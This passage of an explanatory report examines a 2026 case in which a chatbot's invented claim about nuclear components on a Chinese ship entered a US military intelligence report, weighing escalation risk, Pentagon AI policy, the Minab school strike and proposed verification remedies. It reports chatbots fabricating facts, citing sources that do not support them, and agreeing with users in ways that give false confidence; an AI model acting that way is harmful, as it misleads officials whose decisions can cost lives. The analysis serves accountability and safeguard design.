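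The military links were also poorly suited to this case. They were designed for encounters between warships and aircraft in the Pacific, where an American commander has a Chinese counterpart. China has no regional command for the Middle East. The crew of a merchant ship would have called their company, so Beijing would probably have learned of a boarding from the shipowner, and Washington would have sent its explanation through the embassies.

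Contact between the leaders was better. On 8 March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi cited Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing as a sign of good relations. In mid-April, Trump said he had written to Xi asking him not to arm Iran, and Xi had replied that he wasn't. By the time of the Touska seizure, the two governments had set the visit for 14 and 15 May, SAN reported. The visit went ahead as planned, and Xi was due in Washington in September. Both leaders would have had reason to keep a dispute over a ship from ruining these meetings, although a summit also makes humiliation more public. A boarding on 13 May would have been especially awkward. That day, a supertanker belonging to China's state shipping group was already sailing toward the blockade, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Oil Tanker Sails Out of Hormuz Strait in Rare Exit* (2026).

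### From a protest to a shooting

The mildest outcome would have been a short search and release. gCaptain (2026) reported that on about 19 May US forces boarded a ship they suspected of heading for an Iranian port, searched it, told the crew to change course and let it go. If the Chinese ship's captain had cooperated, Beijing might have protested and asked for compensation, and the public might have heard little about the boarding.

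There was a recent precedent. In November 2025, before the war, American special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized and destroyed dual-use goods bound from China to Iran, according to Faucon and Seligman (2025) in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*. Ward, in *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*, adds that the ship was several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and later continued its voyage. The raid did not prevent the Beijing summit. But it was easier for China to tolerate, because the Americans found what they were looking for and Ward does not describe the ship as Chinese.

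If US forces had held the ship for days and found nothing, China would probably have retaliated economically. An analyst in the Miami Herald thought that seizing a ship in lawful trade with China would be a "significant escalation", but that China would respond in fields where it has the advantage, such as finance and supply chains, and probably not in the strait. China had used this kind of pressure in 2025, when it restricted exports of the rare earth metals that American carmakers and weapons makers need. On 2 May 2026 it ordered companies in China not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese firms over Iranian oil, the first use of a power it had created in 2021.

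The worst outcomes would have begun with the ship's captain refusing to stop. On 6 May a Navy jet fired its cannon into the rudder of an Iranian-flagged tanker that had ignored warnings, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel in Gulf of Oman Attempting to Violate Blockade* (2026). Doing the same to a Chinese ship could have killed Chinese sailors because of a false intelligence report. Beijing would then have faced public anger like that after the US bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999, but with a stronger navy. It could plausibly have responded by sending warships to escort Chinese merchant ships, and a nervous officer on either side could then have started a fight that neither government wanted.

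### How near was a war?

The main argument that the risk was high is that events could have gone wrong quickly. American forces in the region were used to firing on ships, Chinese leaders would have had to respond in public, and the Americans would have believed for some time that they were right. Such a belief can persist even after a search finds nothing, as it did in 1993, when some officials decided that the crew must have dumped the chemicals. If the ship had been carrying dual-use goods, the boarding party might even have thought it had found proof.

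China's behaviour that spring suggests it would have tried to avoid a fight. The Washington Times (2026) reported that China called the blockade "dangerous and irresponsible" but did not threaten to act against it. *China Calls US Blockade of Iranian Ports ‘Dangerous and Irresponsible’* (2026) reports that the Rich Starry, a Chinese-owned tanker, left the Gulf on the blockade's first full day and then apparently turned back. After US forces fired on the Touska, which Iran's military said had come from China, Beijing expressed concern about a "forced interception" and urged everyone to respect the ceasefire, according to Daily Dispatch's *China voices concern about US seizure of Iranian cargo ship* (2026). China was also reportedly pressing Iran to compromise. It wanted the strait open and its oil imports back, and a naval battle with the United States would have secured neither.

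A rough calculation suggests that the boarding was very unlikely to lead to war. CENTCOM says that from April to June its forces turned back more than 140 ships and disabled nine that would not comply, so about 6% of these encounters ended in disabling fire. If China would have answered one in 20 such shootings with force, and one in five of those clashes would have grown into a war, the chance of war from the boarding was 0.06 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 6 in 10,000. The last two figures are guesses, and fairly pessimistic ones, but even a chance ten times higher would be below 1%. That is a terrible risk for two nuclear powers to run because of a chatbot's mistake, but it is too small to say that the mistake almost started a war.

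Renewed fighting with Iran was a more likely result. A fragile ceasefire held for much of the spring while Trump considered new attacks, and one of his stated reasons for the war was to prevent an Iranian bomb. A report that parts for a bomb were arriving by sea, followed by a boarding that seemed to confirm it, could have helped persuade him to resume the bombing. CNN's source may have had this in mind, or may just have been frightened by how far the operation had got. On the public record, the false report nearly caused a serious crisis with China, of a kind the two governments had previously settled without fighting, but only after months.

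## The Pentagon's push for AI and whether it caused the error

Some coverage, including the title of Ornedo's Daily Beast article, blamed the false report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's effort to speed up the military's use of AI. Whether that is fair depends mostly on how his orders had changed intelligence analysts' work by the spring of 2026.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Hegseth issued the strategy as a memorandum on 9 January 2026, about seven weeks before the war with Iran began. It was one of three memorandums issued that day on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for military contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Trump administration had renamed the Defense Department the "Department of War". Hegseth presented the new policy in a speech on 12 January.

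The Pentagon's aim was an "AI-first" military. The phrase has no exact definition, but roughly means that staff should use AI wherever it could help, from the battlefield to the payroll office. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists ways to achieve this, including more experiments with AI models, fewer bureaucratic obstacles, and investment in fields where the United States already leads, such as computing power.

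The War Department planned to carry out the strategy through seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in warfighting, intelligence and administration. One is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support. Schuler notes that it covers everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the military's term for the steps between finding a target and striking it. An intelligence project is meant to turn what the United States learns about other countries' technology into new weapons more quickly, which has little to do with working out what a merchant ship is carrying.

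The project closest to the analyst's work is GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN's quotation from the memo, reports that the goal was to give all of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading models, however secret the material they handled. Hegseth's intended users therefore included an analyst working with secret intercepts.

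Hegseth also wanted faster approvals. In the speech, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks". They included "authority to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network, and "test and evaluation". Testing matters more here because it is how an organisation finds out how often a chatbot makes things up and on what kinds of question.

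A Barrier Removal Board was to meet monthly, with power to waive any non-statutory requirement that slowed the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That power would cover most of the department's own rules on testing and responsible use. It probably would not cover the analytic standards for intelligence reports, because those come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which is outside the Pentagon. No account of the ship incident mentions a waiver.

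Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't always do what their users intend. He also called for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. Faster access could have reduced errors like the one about the ship, since newer models tend to guess less.

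### Which chatbots staff could use

The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Hegseth told staff to "log in, learn" the platform and make it part of their daily work immediately, according to Lawfare. All service members, civilian employees and contractors could use it for tasks such as research and drafting documents. It was cleared for sensitive information, but not for classified information.

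| Chatbot | Network | Position by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, on GenAI.mil | Unclassified | Open to all staff since December 2025 |
| Grok and ChatGPT, on GenAI.mil | Unclassified | The department had announced both as additions |
| Claude, mainly through Palantir's software | Classified | In use, though the Pentagon had ordered its removal |
| Tools that individual services and commands had acquired | Both | Varied from one organisation to another |

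The analyst's chatbot probably ran on a classified network, so it was more likely one of the tools in the last two rows than GenAI.mil, the site Hegseth had told everyone to use. The military had some of those tools before Hegseth took office. In 2023 an Army corps began using a language model from Scale AI on a classified network. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would be available for secret work.

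The Pentagon was also changing AI suppliers that spring. After a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the opening attack on Iran still relied on them. In March the Pentagon gave its offices six months to remove them, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, while rival companies competed for the work. Staff who knew one model's typical errors would have had to learn another's. This could plausibly have caused mistakes, but nothing connects it to the false report about the ship.

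The department offered free training with GenAI.mil. When it launched the site, it also said that connecting Gemini to Google Search would make its answers reliable and greatly reduce hallucinations. That is partly true for questions about public facts, but a web search would reveal little about the crates on one ship, and it isn't available on a classified network. Staff who believed the assurance might also have put too much trust in the tools they used for classified work.

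### The responsible AI principles and the offices behind them

In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Schuler writes that the department has kept principles of this kind and expects staff to use appropriate judgment.

Two of the five principles apply directly to the ship incident. "Traceable" means, among other things, that people who use a system understand how it works and can audit its data sources. A claim about nuclear components that nobody had traced to a document doesn't meet that standard. "Reliable" means that a system has well-defined uses and has been tested for them. Testing a chatbot on summarising long documents doesn't show that it can identify cargo.

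Someone has to turn principles this general into instructions. That was largely the job of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, set up in 2022, whose responsible AI staff published a toolkit of questions and checks for project managers. In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders placed the office under the department's research and engineering chief, so it no longer reported directly to them. In the January memo's passage on responsible AI, Hegseth contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", but he complained mostly about political bias in models and did not abolish the duty to use judgment.

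Independent testing shrank as well. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

These cuts are only loosely connected to the chatbot's mistake. The testing office mostly examines large programs such as aircraft and missiles, and even with its full staff it might never have looked at a chatbot that one command had acquired. If it had, it would probably have reported that the chatbot sometimes invented things, which most users already knew. The analyst needed a rule about what to do with the chatbot's answers before putting them into a report.

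### Different tools and different rules

CNN found that no such rule applied across the whole military. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to several US officials, different parts of the government used different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources warned there were no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets.

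SOCPAC may have had strict rules of its own that the analyst ignored. But an officer at CENTCOM who received a report from Hawaii had no common standard to rely on, and could not tell from the document how many of the sources its author had opened.

Letting commands choose their own AI tools has some advantages. A unit translating radio calls and a unit planning fuel deliveries need different software, and if they all used one model, they would all share its mistakes. But commands can follow the same minimum rule for checking claims while using different tools. The US military similarly stores hundreds of types of ammunition from many makers under shared safety rules.

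Analysts were also under pressure to use AI to produce reports faster, according to TechSpot's summary of CNN's reporting. The memo helps explain where such pressure could come from. In a passage quoted by GovCIO Media, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to manage "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive variables, where cycle time is how long a piece of work takes from start to finish. By these measures, an analyst who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report does better than one who spends the afternoon looking for the original manifest, and the figures won't show the reason for the delay.

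Warnings about this were public around the time of the incident. In March, Defense One (2026) applied recent research on chatbots to the work of military analysts. A Princeton paper it cited found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence and kept them from looking beyond their existing beliefs. An analyst who already suspected the ship would have been easily misled.

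### The case that the push caused the error

The argument against Hegseth's policy is usually made in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it would go something like this:

1. Hegseth's orders led more analysts to use chatbots, or led those who already had them to use them for more important work.
2. Pressure for speed made this analyst rely on the chatbot and skip the checks.
3. The department sped up the use of AI without requiring anyone to verify what it produced.
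4. The officers who received the report were also in a hurry, so they acted on it before asking for the evidence.
5. Without the push, the false report would therefore not have set off a military operation.

Ornedo comes closest to asserting all of this, while others make part of the case. In Feng's article, Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai says that the military benefits of AI become risks when speed takes precedence over verification. In an opinion piece summarised in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender cite the incident to argue that policymakers worry too much about a hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI already in use where mistakes have serious consequences.

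CNN's article discussed the strategy alongside the incident, but in the passages that other outlets quote, neither its reporters nor its sources say that the strategy caused it.

The third step has the best support. The officials who spoke to CNN described the lack of a common standard for verification, and the published parts of the strategy don't set one. It is fair to criticize Hegseth for giving orders about speed in January while leaving verification to each command. His predecessors hadn't created a common standard either, but they hadn't told three million people to start using chatbots immediately.

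The dates weaken the first step. The strategy was between two and five months old when the false report circulated, and the department had scheduled the first demonstrations of its main projects for July. Large organisations seldom change that quickly. Hegseth's instruction to use AI every day was a little older, but it applied to a site that wasn't cleared for classified information. The analyst could have been using the same chatbot for a year, since before the strategy existed.

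The wider push began even earlier. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster, also out of concern about China. That year, Marines sailing in the Pacific tried out a chatbot for analysing intelligence, and the Air Force opened an experimental one to its staff. This wider push certainly helped give the analyst access to a chatbot, but nobody outside the military can tell whether the January strategy did.

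The second and fourth steps concern what particular people felt and did. The analyst may have been rushing to meet a quota, or may have been under no pressure and simply believed the AI's answer.

### How much more likely did the push make it?

A policy can raise the risk of an accident without being the cause of a particular one. Courts face the same difficulty when a factory's chemicals raise the rate of a disease that people also get without them. Suppose that R is the risk of a serious AI error with the policy, divided by the risk without it. On the simplest assumptions, the share of errors that would not have happened without the policy is:

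(R − 1) ÷ R

If the Pentagon's AI strategy doubled the risk of such errors, it caused half of those that occurred under it, and if it raised the risk by 50%, it caused a third. The strategy is therefore more likely than not to have caused the false report about the Chinese ship only if it more than doubled the risk.

That could have happened. If the push tripled how often analysts asked chatbots about important intelligence, with no change in the chatbots' accuracy, R is 3 and the share is two-thirds. But the push was also supposed to bring in newer models. If those made a third fewer errors per question, R falls to 2 and the share to a half. These figures are invented. Real ones would come from usage records on classified networks before and after January 2026 and a count of errors in a sample of answers.

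### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is that one analyst misused the chatbot. The analyst apparently either did not compare the answer with the intelligence on the manifest or misread it. People who produce intelligence are responsible for it, whatever software they use, and millions of office workers know by now that chatbots make things up. If the analyst's command required a check and the analyst skipped it, the analyst deserves much of the blame.

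CNN's sources had seen comparable errors before, which counts against this explanation. If several people in different offices make the same kind of mistake, retraining or dismissing one of them won't stop it. An organisation that gives a fallible tool to many busy people should also expect some of them to trust it too much, as the trained doctors did in the experiment with planted errors.

Wartime haste is another possible cause. Officers had limited time to act while the ship was under way, and those in the Middle East also faced the threat of missiles. They had strong reasons to act on a report of nuclear components and check the details later. Haste explains the behaviour of the people who received the report better than it explains the analyst's, because the analyst was in Hawaii, away from the fighting, and SOCPAC wasn't running the war. Still, a war raises demand for intelligence everywhere,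 so some of the pressure to write faster may have come from the war rather than the memo.

A third possibility is that review was already weak before language models were available. American intelligence misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes and the cargo of the Yinhe, and marked the wrong building in Belgrade, all without AI. In each case, the claim got far before anyone with the right knowledge could stop it. The Yinhe case is the hardest for critics of AI to explain, because the error was so similar and the US government publicly stood by it for weeks. The officials who investigated the AI-assisted report in 2026 did well by comparison.

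But AI can make an old weakness worse by increasing the amount of material that people have to review. The military's Maven Smart System, for example, gathers data from many sources and helps officers choose targets. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the system (GZERO Media, 2026). She says that officers' ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, although commanders still make the final decisions.

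If a careful check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift. Checking 5,000 takes 104 people. If the headquarters still has 21, they have two minutes for each target. The actual time pressure is lower because officers don't check or strike everything the software proposes. A larger volume of intelligence reports also leaves less time for each, so a supervisor who used to read four a day and now gets twelve will ask fewer questions about each one.

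In the most likely account, which combines these explanations, an analyst trusted a chatbot too much, in an organisation that encouraged their use but had no common rule for checking their output, and the war made the result seem urgent. The January strategy probably made this kind of error somewhat more likely, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it caused this one.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

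Defenders of the strategy argue that too much caution can also lead to deaths. The United States collects far more intercepts, images and documents than its analysts can read, and the unread material may include evidence of a real weapons shipment or a warning of an attack. People may die if nobody reads it in time, but newspapers won't report that a chatbot could have found it, so missed warnings are often less visible than false alarms.

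Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind on AI in case it one day has to fight China or another adversary that has adopted it faster, according to the extract on Slashdot. If Chinese staff officers could find targets and move forces in minutes while Americans took hours, the Americans might lose ships before they had finished checking their evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy* reports Hegseth's view that the department has to "unleash experimentation" to lead in military AI. Experiments do teach people what a tool is bad at, and soldiers who first use a chatbot in the middle of a war will probably use it worse than those who have practiced.

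This is a good argument for adopting AI quickly, and Chinese officers may well find it as persuasive as American officers do. It is a much weaker argument for skipping checks. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence on the manifest might have taken minutes, while the ship was probably hours or days from anywhere. Skipping that check saved almost no time, and the error then wasted a good deal of the military's time, along with the flying hours of however many aircraft had taken off.

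Sometimes the delay caused by checking an AI's output matters. Sailors with a missile coming at them have seconds, so they have to trust the machine or do without it. A boarding leaves more time to check, and Hegseth's memo would have been better if it had distinguished between the two situations.

### Was the ship an isolated case?

TechSpot reports that officials told CNN the military had run into AI hallucinations on occasions other than the ship incident. Published accounts include no details of these, so the officials' remark could cover anything from hallucinations that an analyst caught and deleted to ones that reached a commander.

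It would be surprising if this were the only such error, since even careful staff will miss some if enough people use the tools. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 analysts each ask a chatbot one important question a day, that 1% of the answers are seriously wrong, and that people catch 99.9% of the wrong ones. The chatbots would produce 100 wrong answers a day, and about one every ten days would get through, or roughly nine in a spring. Most would concern matters too small to set off an operation.

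### The school in Minab

The gravest error that people have attributed to military AI happened at the start of the same war, in late February, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Published death tolls differ, partly because some count only children. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children, and TechSpot a total of 168 people, most of them children. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a digest of other outlets' reports, puts the total at about 175 to 180, most of them girls between 7 and 12. According to TechSpot, the United States is widely blamed for the attack, and UN-backed experts have flagged it as a possible war crime.

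People suspected AI almost at once. Lyngaas, citing several sources, reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military was using Claude and other tools to sift data and flag possible targets for commanders. American forces were also striking quickly, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times.

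The evidence that has come out since then points mainly to old data. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM had worked out the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. The agency's database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school for years. The note that investigators found, and that others had missed, identified the place as a school, but it was in a system that did not exchange data with the one the targeters used.

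*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who hold people responsible. The Guardian ran an article on 26 March under a headline saying that AI "got the blame" and that the truth was "far more worrying". TechSpot links to that article when it suggests that AI targeting may have contributed, which somewhat misleads readers who don't follow the link.

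Admiral Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and that humans had approved the strike. Human approval doesn't show that anyone checked the target, because an officer could approve it after looking only at its label in the database. Some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had helped pick the school and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Verification also matters legally, because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible steps to make sure a target is military.

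AI could have contributed in two ways even if the database was the source of the error. The software could have taken the false label and proposed the school as a target, or it could have produced so many targets that officers had no time to look at a recent satellite photograph. The second possibility is the more serious criticism of Hegseth's approach, but militaries prepare much of the target list for the opening day of a war months or years in advance. If the school was on such a list, planners had plenty of time to check it and did not, and the speed of the software on the day made little difference.

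Minab is therefore poor evidence that chatbots invent targets. The database entry had presumably once been correct, whereas the chatbot in the ship case generated a new, false claim. The Pentagon can even cite the school to support its strategy. As The Decoder notes, AI is supposed to close the kind of gap that investigators found, and a program searching every system for mentions of the building might have found the missed note. Finding it would have helped only if an officer had then read it and taken the school off the list.

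The targeting records should show when the school building was first put on a target list, who last reviewed it, and whether Maven proposed it as a target or only displayed it. If the building was listed before Maven existed, AI did not select it.

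## Reactions and proposed remedies

On 21 September, three days after CNN's story, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons announced a letter asking Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to let inspectors general investigate both the strike on the school and the false report about the ship. The senators treated the two as signs of the same problem. Inspectors general are internal investigators who report to Congress as well as to the heads of their departments.

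### The senators' letter

Warner was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Reed was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons on the subcommittee that handles military spending. People in these posts can receive classified briefings, but in the passages of their letter quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators cite only public reports and call the error about the ship a "potential AI-hallucination". Either they had not been told more or they could not say so publicly. The letter shows they took CNN's story seriously but does not confirm it. The title of Reed's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, is less cautious and refers to "Faulty AI-Assisted Intelligence & Operations".

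The senators mainly blame policy. They write that the agencies put faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of "effective governance", and they criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25. In that memorandum, issued in October 2024, Biden told agencies to adopt AI faster. It came with a framework of limits, including one that closely fits the ship incident. Agencies could not issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to readers.

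The framework applied to the military's national security systems as well as to the intelligence agencies, so it would have covered SOCPAC more clearly than the intelligence directives did. If the administration revoked the framework before the spring, the analyst no longer had to follow that rule. If the administration revoked it later, the report may have broken the rule, though the analyst could have argued that the analysis did not rest "solely" on AI because the chatbot had used real intelligence.

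In their letter, the senators call for standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No organisation could achieve this, since people don't catch all of their own errors either. The senators also describe the Minab strike as a case of an AI targeting platform using outdated data, although the published findings suggest that the database was more at fault than the AI.

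The three senators' most useful request is for investigators to find out whether the military has had other serious, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting. CNN's sources said there had been similar errors, and an inspector general could look for them in the military's own files. The senators' request for unrestricted access matters because the defense secretary can legally stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some intelligence and operational matters on national security grounds, although he must then give Congress his reasons. The senators were in the minority party at the time and could not order an investigation themselves.

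The Pentagon's public answer to CNN's story, its statement about "rigorous verification", did not address how this report had got through.

### Reactions in China

Global Times (环球时报), a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, covered the story within hours. Its Chinese-language post, *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), says the false report claimed that the ship was carrying the components to Iran. CNN did not report a destination, so the newspaper seems to have guessed the obvious one.

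Its English article the next day was more diplomatic. Shen Yi, who directs a research institute on internet governance at Fudan University, told Feng that the incident made it a practical necessity for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. He said the two countries would not have to share their algorithms, military models or sensitive data to agree on ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises.

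China's Foreign Ministry does not appear to have commented publicly on the ship. In 1993 the Chinese government publicised the Yinhe dispute and demanded an apology, but American warships had followed that ship for weeks. In 2026 nobody had stopped or named the ship, and Xi was about to visit Washington. Beijing had little to gain from a protest, and a state newspaper could criticise the Americans without committing the government to anything.

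### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying on 26 September that Trump and Xi had discussed AI in depth when they met. A reporter had noted that the Americans used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" when they presented the results of the visit, and had asked for China's comment. The spokesperson replied that China respected the American wording, and that all sides could exchange views and look for consensus as the technology developed.

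The question implies that the American account of the results mentioned AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term doesn't mean that the leaders talked only about machines cleverer than people. A news site carried the state broadcaster's version of the same answer, 央视新闻's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), beside a headline about an eight-point consensus between the two countries. But the spokesperson's answer doesn't commit either government to a rule about AI, let alone one about checking intelligence.

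In an earlier, more specific statement, made in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The promise on nuclear weapons concerns a single decision, so it would not have covered the planned boarding. Humans were also in control throughout, since officers read the report, planned the boarding and called it off. People in control can still make terrible decisions if their information is false. In a nuclear crisis, for example, a president could decide alone whether to launch but rely on a chatbot's mistaken claim that the other side was preparing to attack. The sentence about prudence is broad enough to include intelligence analysis, but too vague for anyone to say what would violate it.

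The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a closer fit. It covers systems that combine intelligence data and calls for training to reduce automation bias. But it isn't binding, and China is not among the more than 50 countries that have endorsed it. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign another declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

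Shen's idea could still help. For example, the two governments could agree that each may urgently ask the other about a suspicious cargo. The Yinhe incident shows the weakness of such an arrangement, because Washington asked in 1993, Jiang Zemin answered truthfully, and the Americans did not believe him. The arrangement would need some way to verify the answers, such as a quick inspection in a third country's port.

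### What the critics blamed

The technology site Ars Technica was among those that blamed the model. In a passage quoted by Feng, it called the incident an example of "a hallucinating AI ruining the reliability of a professional report". The chatbot's answer affected the report only because somebody included it without checking it. But the chatbot's makers also chose to sell a product that presents guesses as facts, and most users don't have the time or the documents to check all of its answers.

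Many social media users blamed the analyst and the intelligence system. According to 环球时报, they accused the US military of using AI as a scapegoat for its existing faults. They pointed out that the chatbot's mistake mattered only because the analyst believed it, and that American intelligence had made worse mistakes without AI. Their examples were the weapons that Iraq turned out not to have and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which American cruise missiles destroyed in August 1998.

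US officials said the Sudanese factory was linked to nerve gas, mainly because of a soil sample in which a laboratory had found a chemical used to make the gas. Other experts soon questioned the sample, and the United States never produced convincing evidence that the factory had made weapons. As with the ship, goods or chemicals were taken as signs of a secret purpose, and too much depended on one piece of evidence.

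These users are right that AI did not create the weakness, but it reduces the work a false claim requires. An agent had to collect the Sudanese soil and a laboratory had to test it, whereas an analyst with a chatbot can produce a dozen such well-written claims in an afternoon.

Criticism of the review process began before CNN's story. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing on 16 September at which witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. They argued that AI now helps to find and recommend targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The ship incident only partly supports this argument, because officials did find the error in time.

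Ornedo, Shen and the senators put more of the blame on policy, although Hegseth's strategy was only a few months old when the false report circulated.

These explanations lead to different remedies. A better model would not stop an analyst from skipping a check, and another officer could still receive an unsupported report after the analyst behind this one was punished. Seven remedies have come up in the debate or already exist in some American rule. The times below are rough estimates.

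| Remedy | Step in the ship incident that it would have changed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Label on AI-assisted text | Officers reading the report | Seconds |
| Link from each claim to its source | The analyst's writing and any review before release | 10 to 30 minutes a report |
| Second independent source before force | The decision to board | Hours or days |
| Log of queries | The investigation afterwards | Almost none for the analyst |
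| Analyst training | The analyst's reading of the answer | A few hours a year |
| Limit on chatbots in targeting | Possibly none | Depends on the limit |
| One verification standard | Release of the report and planning of the boarding | Minutes for each important claim |

### Labels

The intelligence director's directive on AI and the framework that came with Biden's memorandum both provided for some kind of label. Such a label on the ship report could have led a CENTCOM officer to call Hawaii before anyone planned a boarding.

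An officer reading the report would learn too little from the label "AI-assisted", which could mean that a program corrected the spelling or that it invented the cargo. A more useful label would appear beside each important claim and distinguish between text that AI only formatted, a summary whose sources the analyst has opened, and a conclusion that nobody has checked. A good reason to require the last label is that an analyst would have been embarrassed to put it on a sentence about nuclear components.

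Labels could also make things worse if people apply them unevenly. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the ones without warnings. If only half the military's analysts labelled their AI-assisted reports, officers might trust the other half's reports too much.

### Links from claims to sources

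American intelligence standards already require citations in finished reports. A stricter standard would require every important claim to link to the exact passage that supports it. The analyst would then have had to find a passage in the manifest or an intercept showing that the ship was carrying nuclear components. CNN's source said the report was "entirely false", so there was probably no such passage.

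Software can add links in seconds, but opening and checking them takes longer. If an average report contains five important claims and each takes four minutes to check, checking a report takes 20 minutes. An analyst who writes six reports a day would lose two hours, which is a serious delay in a war. Limiting the requirement to claims that could lead to the use of force would greatly reduce the time needed, since most reports contain no such claims.

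A chatbot may link to a real document that doesn't support its claim, as the models in the HalluHard test often did. The officer who receives the report may lack the clearance to open a linked intercept. Someone at the originating command should therefore open the links and check that they support the claims before the report goes out. This check would not catch a claim based on a false manifest.

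### A second independent source

Tian Feng, the former SenseTime official, advised checking several sources. This advice could become a rule that forces may not board a ship until they find support for the claim in evidence the chatbot has not used. Such a rule would very probably have ruled out boarding the Chinese ship, because the claim was false and a second source was unlikely to repeat the mistake.

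The difficulty is that a real shipment could reach port in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, d the share of false claims that a second source would expose, and L the chance of losing a real shipment by waiting. If B is the harm from a mistaken boarding and H the harm from losing the shipment, waiting is better when:

(1 − p) × d × B > p × L × H

The left side is the harm that waiting prevents on average, and the right side is the harm it causes. If a second source would expose 90% of false claims, the result depends on the other figures like this:

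| Chance that the claim is true | Chance of losing a real shipment by waiting | Wait unless losing it is worse than a mistaken boarding by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 91 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 80% | about 1.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 |

Waiting is almost always right when the evidence is weak and the ship is far from port. But losing parts for a nuclear bomb could easily be twice as bad as a mistaken boarding, so an officer with stronger evidence and a ship about to dock might reasonably board. A strict two-source rule would forbid that. A better rule would let a senior commander waive the second source in writing, with an estimate of how long the ship could safely stay under watch.

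Sources that look independent may also be unreliable. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources supported the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for germ weapons. The main source, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, had made up his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared another of the four a fabricator, but Powell's speech still included his claims.

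### Query logs

A log of queries would provide much of the traceability that the Pentagon's AI principles and the directive on AI call for. Investigators could use it to find out what went wrong and which other reports depend on the same bad answer. The command could then withdraw all of those reports, which the American agencies failed to do with the Iraqi fabricator's claims. The log would not have stopped the ship report, because nobody reads a log while an analyst is working.

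Investigators could also use logs to look for the undisclosed errors that worry the senators, but they would need to check many reports. If one AI-assisted report in 1,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 reports. At half an hour each, checking them would take one person 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. It would be quicker to start with reports that led to an operation.

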